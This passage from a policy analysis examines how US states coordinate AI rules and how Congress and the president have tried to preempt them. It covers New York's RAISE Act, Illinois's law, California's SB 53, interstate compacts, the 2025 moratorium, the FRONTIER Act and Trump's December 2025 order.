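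Orders of this kind also avoid most of the coordination problem. If Mississippi's inventory takes up too much staff time, Mississippi bears nearly all of the cost, so its governor has good reason to weigh that cost properly. In the first worked example, a state that bore the whole cost of 10 for a benefit of 2 would drop the rule.

The exception is companies that sell to state governments. About 30 percent of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked concerned government's own use of AI, which they included because purchasing standards affect vendors. Executive orders have the same effect. A startup that sells one benefits program to several states may have to disclose its generative AI in California, pass a technology office's review in Louisiana, and answer an agency's inventory questions in Mississippi. Compliance costs would spread more widely if a state's terms covered products it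 was not buying, as California's proposed certifications might.

Governors have probably influenced the patchwork of state AI rules more through the legislative process than through executive orders. Youngkin's veto kept a Colorado-style law out of Virginia, and Polis's task force produced the framework that replaced Colorado's original law.

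## How states coordinate without a federal law

States can solve part of the coordination problem themselves. The problem is that some rules differ between states for no good reason, and that no single state has enough reason to pay for some safety rules. States' options range from copying another government's wording, which they can drop at any time, to joining an interstate compact, which binds its members like a contract. So far, copying has aligned state AI rules much more than any formal agreement has.

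### Borrowed definitions and standards

Mississippi's and Louisiana's 2025 orders define AI in nearly the same words, though Mississippi's required an inventory and Louisiana's froze purchases. Mississippi took its definition from a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401, which defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. A governor can adopt this definition by order. Because the two states' definitions are so similar, a vendor that sells to both has to determine only once whether its product counts as AI.

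Many states also refer to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. The framework is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. States that use it do not have to invent their own methods, but it does not set a passing score, so two agencies can both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

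States can agree on broad aims for AI more easily than on specific requirements. In 2024 the National Governors Association's *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence* listed twenty states with executive orders or other executive action on AI since August 2023. It found that they shared a desire for AI that is "responsible, ethical, beneficial, and trustworthy", but those terms don't specify what a vendor should test.

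Legislators can also copy model policies from private groups. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organization of state legislators and businesses, has published AI policies that favor light regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit*. If Republican legislatures copied those policies and Democratic ones copied California's laws, companies would face two main versions of AI law, which would still be much easier to follow than fifty.

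States can also copy each other's mistakes. In 2025 California required large online platforms to label AI-generated content, and Governor Newsom then asked legislators to fix the law before it took effect. The idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, a critique of state AI rules. A state that copies an untested rule gains uniformity but loses the main benefit of letting states experiment.

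### How New York adopted California's text

New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence that state AI laws are converging. It began as a very different bill from California's SB 53. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed that she would sign the original and the legislature would then amend it.

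Illinois used both laws as models for the act that Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The comparison below draws on Cooley and on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | New York, 2025 version | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or derived from such a model | Over 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California |
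| Large developers | Defined by spending on computing | Revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of the worst harms | 100 or more | More than 50 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
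| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million for each | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |

Much of this convergence came from New York weakening its rules, since it dropped its audits and its release ban. But New York also adopted requirements from California that the first version of its bill lacked, including a public report on each new model and regular summaries of the risks from a developer's own use of its models. The two states' rules on whistleblowers became less alike because New York dropped its protections.

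Some smaller differences between the New York and California laws also remain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law exempts university research and lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm. The law also covers only models that companies develop or operate at least partly in New York, which may make it easier to defend than SB 53 against a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

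IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls New York's shift a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules. Lawyers disagree about whether Illinois continued the trend. Latham & Watkins expects developers' existing compliance programs to need only modest adjustments before the audits begin, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law adds to an "emerging patchwork".

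For now, a developer can satisfy all three states' laws by reporting incidents within 72 hours, protecting whistleblowers, registering where required and hiring an auditor. The audit will add cost, but it doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

Duplicate paperwork remains a problem. All three laws let a developer meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. These provisions do not cover a report filed in another state, so a developer may have to report the same incident to three state governments. The legislatures could easily fix this by accepting a shared form.

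Agreement on the basic approach extends beyond these three states. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compared nine American and international frameworks for frontier AI and found four measures in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing a model's risks and reducing them. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have a similar structure. The June 2026 House proposal would make the approach national, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Even the free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

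This also helps with the second half of the coordination problem, because leaving three large states would be even harder for developers than leaving one. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Audacy's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

But the three states don't have to keep their laws alike. CSIS found that by mid-2026 the kill switch had disappeared from newer state bills, but Newsom's November report revived it. If California's legislature adopts that report's proposals, New York and Illinois will have to amend their laws or accept new differences.

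The similarity between SB 53 and the RAISE Act also helps very few companies, because hardly any can afford to train a frontier model. A startup that sells a chatbot or hiring software gains nothing from it. Engine, which represents startups, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026 and considers inconsistency a bigger problem than any single rule.

### Governors, legislators and attorneys general

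Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who chairs the National Governors Association, announced a bipartisan governors' group on AI around October 1, 2026. "The governors cannot just sit on our hands," he said (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). Moore, a Democrat, leads the group with fellow Democrat Josh Stein of North Carolina and Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah.

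The group published its principles on November 22. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) presents them as a way to "promote consistency across state frameworks" and to inform the incoming Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, describes their main points:

- The federal government would handle national and international risks from AI development, while states would govern how people and organizations use AI.
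- Independent reviewers would check advanced models, and developers would report serious incidents.
- Federal and state rules would avoid duplication and conflict, and would not favor large companies over small ones.
- Safeguards would match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments would review them regularly.

The proposed division of labor is sensible, but the principles are not binding on governors, and after two weeks there was no evidence that the principles had changed any state's rules. In the month before Moore announced the group, governors in five states acted on AI, and their measures had little in common.

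The National Governors Association's working group on jobs has a narrower task. It began in January 2026 and includes governors' advisers from more than 20 states, according to the association's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The advisers meet every two months and agreed to produce a roadmap for governors by November. The association planned for the roadmap to survey existing policies, suggest new ones and show how states could reorganize their own workforces around AI.

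In July, the association also announced a $1 million partnership on state AI policy with the nonprofit RAISE US, which has no connection to New York's act (Peck (2026), in *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*). This work can keep states from duplicating research, and a roadmap is well timed for governors who take office in January. It will do less to align legal duties because it concerns job training and state staffing, which mostly affect a state's own residents and can safely vary between states.

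Legislators also coordinate through a multistate working group on AI, but this does not guarantee lasting laws. The approach the group helped develop led to a Connecticut bill that failed in 2024 and to Colorado's 2024 act, which Colorado has since repealed.

A smaller group has tried to coordinate on frontier AI. In September 2026, AI policy leaders from California, Illinois and New York called for developers to negotiate shared development timelines with policymakers, according to *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026). Independent outsiders would verify that companies kept to the timelines. The three states have similar laws they could amend together, but for now the plan is only a request.

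Attorneys general can do more because they can enforce laws as well as propose them, but their largest joint step on AI in 2026 was a letter. On September 24, about two dozen of them asked congressional leaders for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols", including federal oversight of safety testing. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) counts 23 states but names 24.

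States could also sue together. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies, and the settlement restricted cigarette marketing in all of them. A similar settlement with an AI developer could set common rules without a new statute, although the states would first need evidence that the company had broken existing law.

Sharing the work would also make safety rules more attractive to states. In the earlier example of ten equal states, no state would pay 4 for inspections worth only 2 to its own residents. If three states split the cost of one inspection program, each would pay about 1.3 for a benefit of 2. The other seven would benefit without paying, but the three would still have reason to go ahead. California, New York and Illinois could similarly share the staff who read developers' safety reports.

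### Shared purchasing and vendor reviews

States already buy many products through cooperative contracts. A lead state runs the competition and negotiates the main terms, and other states buy under the same contract. This could spare AI vendors from bidding separately in each state. But participating states can usually add their own terms, so requirements may still differ between states.

The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly local governments that the city of San José started in 2023, offers templates for AI policies and vendor contracts, and a factsheet that vendors fill out to describe their systems. Any agency can use these documents without a new law if they fit its existing purchasing rules. The factsheet saves a vendor time only if many buyers accept it.

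A governor could go further and tell agencies to accept another state's review of an AI vendor, if state purchasing law allows it. Texas has done something similar for cloud computing by accepting outside security certifications in place of its own full review. This would work for AI only if both states were buying the product for the same purpose. Mississippi would learn very little about whether a tool can judge benefits claims from Louisiana's approval of it for summarizing meetings.

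Governors can also order agencies to share their AI inventories and test results with other states. The benefit is clearest when a system fails, because states considering similar software can check the records before signing a contract. Michigan, for example, abandoned a $47 million system for detecting unemployment fraud after finding a false positive rate of 93 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*. The state then paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit and $78 million for a replacement.

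Existing state AI inventories are hard to compare. California reported in early 2025 that its agencies used no high-risk automated decision systems, while agencies in Mississippi, a much smaller state, listed 13 high-risk projects. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, disputes California's answer. She points out that the state uses software to score unemployment applications for likely fraud, and that officials gathered agencies' answers with two emails.

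States can create AI inventories by statute, as California did in 2023, or by executive order, as Mississippi did, and a statute does not guarantee a better list. A common form, a common definition of "high-risk" and someone to check the answers matter more. Governors could agree on these and include them in their own orders. Maryland's governor has already used an order to create an AI subcabinet that coordinates state agencies, and a group like that could exchange inventories and reviews with other states.

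These steps would reduce needless differences for companies that sell to governments and help agencies avoid unsafe products.

### Uniform acts and interstate compacts

States can align the duties of private companies more firmly only through their legislatures. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, drafts statutes for every state to pass in the same form. Its best-known success is the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales and other business transactions. The commission's drafting committees typically meet three times a year and invite interested groups to take part, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees*.

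The Uniform Law Commission has started its work on AI with government's own use of it. It announced a study committee in September 2023. According to instructions reproduced by CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, the committee was to consider rules on purchasing, audits, disclosure, bias and appeals. The commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI*, from April 2024, sorted state laws and bills into three groups, covering purchasing, procedural safeguards and particular uses of AI.

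The Uniform Law Commission does not appear to have produced a uniform AI act. Its *Study Committees* describes the study committee's job as studying the "need for and feasibility of" an act, which comes before drafting one. Each state's legislature would still have to approve a finished act, and legislatures often change the text. The commission approved a uniform privacy act in 2021, but states have continued to pass their own privacy laws.

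A uniform act is a slow way to remove differences between state laws. It helps even less with safety rules that are too expensive for one state to adopt alone, because each legislature can still leave the cost to other states.

Courts may also bring state law closer together. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors whose work courts often follow, is preparing *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. It scheduled a meeting of the project's advisers for June 2026. If judges in many states adopted the principles, people harmed by AI could sue under similar rules even if no legislature acted. But a court can apply the principles only after someone sues, and a state can override them by statute.

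Of these tools, only an interstate compact firmly binds states to one another. Each legislature passes the same text, which is both a statute and a contract, so a member cannot change the terms alone. States use compacts for subjects such as rivers and professional licenses. The Minnesota Legislature's *Interstate Teacher Mobility Compact*, for example, is a bill to join a "collective regulatory framework" that makes it easier for teachers to move between states.

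No state appears to have proposed a compact on AI. In theory, a compact could give its members one set of definitions and reporting forms, and it could take effect only after enough states had joined. Each state would then have good reason to pay for safety rules, because the other members would be bound to do the same. Getting legislatures to agree on a text would be difficult. So would keeping it up to date, because AI changes quickly and amending a compact usually requires its members to act again.

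Some compacts also need Congress's consent. The Constitution bars states from making "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without it, but the Supreme Court requires it only when an agreement would increase the states' power at the expense of federal authority. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Court upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved. The compact gave its members no power they lacked on their own, and each could reject the commission's rules or leave.

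Under that test, states could probably agree to accept one another's AI audits without Congress's consent. A compact that created a commission with power to stop a model's release nationwide would be much more likely to need that consent, especially if member states could not easily leave.

States might want Congress's consent to a compact even where they do not need it. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), the Supreme Court held that congressional consent turns a compact into federal law if Congress could legislate on its subject. An AI compact with that status would be much safer from claims that it intrudes on federal authority. If Congress had not consented, it could preempt the compact's rules as it could any other state law.

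## What Congress has proposed to preempt

Congress could replace the states' AI rules with a federal law, or forbid states to make such rules and put nothing in their place. Members have proposed both since May 2025, but none of the proposals has become law. The proposals have narrowed. The first would have stopped states from enforcing almost any rule on AI for ten years, while the latest House bill would displace state rules in three areas and impose federal duties in those areas.

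### Express, conflict and field preemption

Federal law can preempt state law expressly. It can also do so by implication, when the two conflict or when federal law controls a whole field. If a federal statute expressly barred states from requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks, California could no longer enforce that requirement in SB 53, even if it had worked well.

Conflict preemption does not require such a clause. Suppose federal law required a developer to keep a dangerous security flaw confidential for 30 days, while a state required the developer to publish it within 15. The developer could not obey both, so the federal rule would prevail.

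Field preemption would take much more federal regulation of AI than Congress has enacted. If Congress created an agency that licensed every frontier model and wrote detailed rules for training, testing and release, a court might strike down a state's extra testing rule even though developers could easily follow both the state and federal rules.

The proposals since 2025 rely mainly on express preemption clauses, so their effect depends mostly on how they define their terms. A ban on state rules about "AI systems" would cover a law on how employers use hiring software. A ban on rules about "developing AI models" would probably leave that law in place, because the employer only uses a model that someone else built. The effect also depends on which kinds of state action a clause names. A clause that displaces any state "law or regulation" may not reach a governor's order, because an order is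 arguably not a law or a regulation.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill containing the first of these preemption clauses. The clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, so the clause would have covered some ordinary statistical software as well as chatbots.

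The House moratorium would have let states keep enforcing laws that removed obstacles to AI or streamlined procedures such as permitting and procurement. It also exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology and provisions that carried criminal penalties. These exceptions would have preserved a criminal ban on deepfakes but not Colorado's 2024 act. The moratorium set no federal standard for AI companies to meet while state rules were on hold.

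The Senate was using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the moratorium to broadband funding. States that took a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and add exceptions, including one for child safety. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later and offered an amendment to remove the provision.

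The Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he knew he had lost. But the moratorium had failed to win a simple majority in a Republican-controlled Senate, and an ordinary bill would usually need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

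### The defense bill and the White House framework

In November 2025, President Trump called for a single federal standard on AI and suggested putting it in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that Republican leaders gave up the attempt in early December. Some Republicans had wanted to let states keep laws that protect children or prevent fraud. Because leaders never settled on a clause, it is unclear exactly which laws it would have displaced, how long it would have lasted, or whether it would have included any federal rules.

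Trump signed his order on state AI laws soon afterward and told his advisers to draft recommendations for Congress. The White House published them on March 20, 2026. They advised Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and in particular to stop states from doing three things:

- regulating the development of AI;
- unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it;
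- penalizing developers when someone else breaks the law with their models.

The framework would let states keep general laws on subjects such as fraud, consumer protection and child safety, as well as their zoning powers and their rules for government use of AI. It set no end date. It recommended that Congress rely on existing agencies and industry standards instead of creating a new AI regulator. States would therefore have lost their frontier safety laws without a comparable federal law to replace them.

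The framework consisted of recommendations and had no legal force. "Undue burdens" would also be a poor statutory test, because companies and states would fight in court over each law. The framework helped shape later proposals, since the two House texts that followed also separate the development of AI from its use.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months seeking a Democratic partner for a bill to preempt state AI laws, according to LawAI, a research group on law and AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They argued in an op-ed that AI policy "can only be built to last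 if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce any law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before releasing the model, such as training it, fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could regulate anything that happens at or after release. They would also keep their general laws and common law, so an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence. The preemption clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

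The line between development and use is hard to apply. Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The ban applies to a product already on the market, so the draft's wording would protect the ban from preemption. But a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the state was in effect regulating training. The word "specifically" should help the state, because the ban would not mention training.

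The draft would clearly have preempted some state laws. A document from Trahan's office listed California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of the state's law on watermarking AI content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The document also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft's text is less clear on whether it would preempt those laws, because they also require developers to report incidents that happen after a model's release.

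In exchange, developers of frontier models would have had new federal duties:

- Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks.
- Violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day.
- Leading developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
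- Employers could not retaliate against whistleblowers, who could recover twice their lost pay.

The draft would have barred state rules on developing any AI model but imposed federal safety duties only on frontier developers. A company that trained a small model to screen tenants, for example, would have faced neither state rules on training and pre-release testing nor the draft's federal audits.

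The draft would also have displaced state law outside its preemption section, by making licensed auditors immune from state lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had audited. Victims could have sued an auditor only in federal court, only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove willful misconduct, rather than carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence.

Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups. The sponsors never introduced the draft as a bill and spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier AI.

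### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. Its preemption clause covers developer disclosure requirements, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, but only as they relate to catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as New York's law does.

This is much narrower than the June draft. California could probably keep its rule on training data summaries, for example, because that rule isn't about catastrophic risk. The bill also protects four kinds of state rule:

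- general laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for those who deploy or use AI, as long as they put no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release;
- laws that protect minors;
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state authority than the June draft, but its preemption section has no expiration date. The draft's preemption would have lasted three years.

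Its federal duties grow with the size of the developer, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. Revenue and spending are totals over the previous three years:

| Developer | Threshold | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
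| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Accept continuing assessment by a federally licensed verification organization |

The spending test would cover developers that the state laws miss, because those laws count a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A startup that had spent $2 billion on AI in three years and had annual revenue of $200 million would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. States could no longer write rules on these subjects, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and seek the fines themselves.

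The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other route. This responds to LawAI's argument that legislation was needed to address the use of authorities never designed for frontier AI against a company without due process.

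The word "new" in the preemption clause could cause years of litigation. The clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. If "new" means added after the federal law passed, SB 53 would survive, since California enacted it in 2025. If it means additional to the federal duties, most of SB 53 would be preempted. The second reading is more likely, because Trahan's office says the clause is "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois laws, and "enforce" also suggests that the sponsors had existing laws in mind. Congress could settle the question by naming the laws or deleting "new".

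The three areas also leave out some of the strongest measures states are considering. California's November 2026 report recommended independent testing and 48-hour incident reports, both of which the bill would preempt. It also recommended a state power to shut down a model and limits on recursive self-improvement. The express clause would not clearly reach these last two measures, because neither is a rule on disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, so a developer would have to argue conflict preemption instead. That argument could well succeed if California shut down a model that the commerce secretary had examined and allowed to keep running.

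### What Congress has done since July

The House referred the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee as of September.

That month, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, discussed a separate Senate bill that would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had published no text, so it was unknown how much state law the bill would override. They disagreed over who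 should run the safety tests, and the talks later stalled.

In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described Congress as weighing a "floor". A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. It would give people in every state some protection, but companies would still face stricter rules in California than in Texas.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by December 5. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

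### Four state actions under each proposal

The table shows how four published texts would apply to the kinds of state action covered so far. The moratorium column uses the version the House passed. The table omits the defense bill because lawmakers never agreed on a preemption clause for it.

| State action | 2025 moratorium | March 2026 framework | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
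| Order to inventory agencies' AI | Probably survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| DeepSeek ban on state devices | Unclear | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Purchasing standard for AI | Unclear | Survives | Survives for terms on use, unclear for terms on training | Survives in most cases |
| Frontier safety statute | Blocked for ten years | Preempted | Mostly preempted, unclear for duties after release | Mostly preempted, though whistleblower protections probably survive |

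An inventory order such as Mississippi's is the safest from preemption because it only requires agencies to report the AI they use and puts no duty or limit on any AI product. A company could still have argued that the proposed moratorium's ban on "otherwise regulating" AI covered the order.

The moratorium might have blocked state bans on DeepSeek, since they restrict an AI system and the moratorium had no general exception for government's own computers. States would have argued that an employer who decides which apps its staff may install is not regulating anyone. Virginia could also have argued that its ban, a governor's order, is not a "law or regulation", but that argument was not open to Kansas, whose ban is a statute. All the later texts would leave both bans in place because the bans concern how state employees use a finished product.

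Purchasing standards are the hardest to classify. The moratorium exempted laws that streamlined procurement, but a certification like the one California has planned adds paperwork. The June draft had no exception for purchasing. If California required a benefits program to pass an accuracy test before caseworkers used it, the requirement would survive because it concerns use. If it required the vendor to train its model in a certain way, a court would have to decide whether a contract term can count as regulating development. The market participant doctrine would help the state in that case, as it would have under the moratorium.

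The FRONTIER Act would exempt state rules on "the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments" from preemption. That exception matters to governors because the bill's preemption clause, unlike those in earlier proposals, also names state "orders". But the exception might not cover a purchasing term that required outside safety audits of models the state was not buying.

The last three texts were mainly meant to displace frontier safety statutes. The FRONTIER Act would probably preempt the parts of SB 53 on safety frameworks and incident reports. It would probably not preempt SB 53's whistleblower protections, since a ban on firing someone is not a disclosure, auditing or incident reporting rule. The federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, so the state protections would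 be more valuable than before.

Most of what governors have done by executive order would therefore survive every proposal since the moratorium, but the statutes that bind AI developers would not.

### Who supports preemption

Technology companies have generally wanted Congress to override state AI rules, though they disagree on what terms. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state rules if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium as "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard. The trade group CCIA wants a single set of national rules, and Leading the Future, a political group funded by large Silicon Valley investors, has lobbied for a federal framework that blocks state laws.

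Governors of both parties have resisted preemption. In June 2025, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. When the proposal returned that November, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called it "a subsidy to Big Tech". The principles that Governor Moore's bipartisan group published a year later leave more room for a federal role and divide the work much as the FRONTIER Act does. A governor who accepts those principles would have trouble opposing all preemption, but could still object to a preemption clause that never expires.

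Forty attorneys general told Congress in May 2025 that the moratorium would be "sweeping and wholly destructive" of states' efforts to prevent known harms from AI. Thirty-six opposed preemption again during the debate over the defense bill. About two dozen attorneys general asked for comprehensive federal regulation in a September 2026 letter, so they mainly object to losing state powers before Congress provides a substitute.

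Consumer and safety groups split over the revised House bill. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call in June that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing floor under state AI law into "a federal ceiling". His description was accurate for training and pre-release testing, where the June draft would have barred states from requiring more than Congress did, but not for released AI products, which states could still have regulated. ARI considers the FRONTIER Act an improvement but still wants critical changes.

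Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, opposed the June draft and then endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to the sponsors' statement on Capitol Releases. In another statement on the site, Nat Purser of the auditing nonprofit AVERI called the act the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", citing its auditing rules and narrower preemption. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption effort since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

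Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed a useful test when he rejected the June draft, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium fails this test because it protected nobody. The FRONTIER Act does much better, because it would extend audits and safety frameworks to developers everywhere and allow higher fines than any of the three states can impose. It is harder to say whether the act would still meet the test in 2030, because states could not respond to new dangers in those areas if Congress failed to update the law.

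Many members of Congress want a national standard but disagree about what it must contain before it preempts state rules. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both House texts, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that he prefers "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" to a "fifty-state patchwork". In the Senate talks, Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Blackburn, who ended the 2025 moratorium, wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked the states.

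## What the president can do to state AI rules without Congress

A president cannot repeal a state AI law, but he can send federal lawyers to challenge it in court, try to withhold money from the state, and ask federal agencies to claim authority over the subject. President Trump ordered all three on December 11, 2025, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), soon after Republican leaders dropped preemption from the defense bill. Agencies missed several of the order's deadlines. The Justice Department has backed the AI developer xAI in lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota, but by mid-November 2026 no court had ruled against a state AI law in either case.

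### The administration's case and its deadlines

Trump argues that American companies can win the race with foreign adversaries only if they are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He says fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for startups. He also says some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models and some regulate business beyond their borders. He wants Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but he wants to act against the state laws he considers worst in the meantime.

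Parts of this case are strong. The only law Trump named was Colorado's 2024 act, and the governor who signed it had asked for a national framework. A lawsuit is also a normal way to find out whether a state law is constitutional, since a judge decides.

Critics object that the order would remove state protections without replacing them. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) argues that the order's main goal is to eliminate state laws, despite its title. The order also leaves its key word, "onerous," undefined, so a state cannot tell in advance which laws will get it into trouble. A draft leaked in November criticized both California's SB 53 and Colorado's act. The final order does not mention SB 53, but Bullock thought the administration would probably still target it.

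| Tool | Who must act | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue states | Attorney general | January 10, 2026 | A memo of January 9 established it |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | Still missing on April 24 |
| Conditions on broadband money | Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | Still missing on April 24 |
| Conditions on other grants | All federal agencies | None | Depends on each agency's review |
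| Federal disclosure standard | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start work within 90 days of the list | No deadline until the list appears |
| Statement on deceptive AI | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July |
| Proposal for Congress | Two White House advisers | None | Framework released March 20 |

The delay to the Commerce Department's list matters most because the broadband conditions apply to states with laws on the list, and the FCC's deadline is counted from the list's publication. When Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported the delays, a White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months. Axios also noted that agencies had little time to devise new policies that could survive in court. It is unclear whether the department has published the list since April.

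### Suing over interstate commerce

A Justice Department memo established the AI Litigation Task Force (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026). Trump made challenging state AI laws its "sole responsibility". He suggested arguing that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt them, and he let the attorney general use any other arguments.

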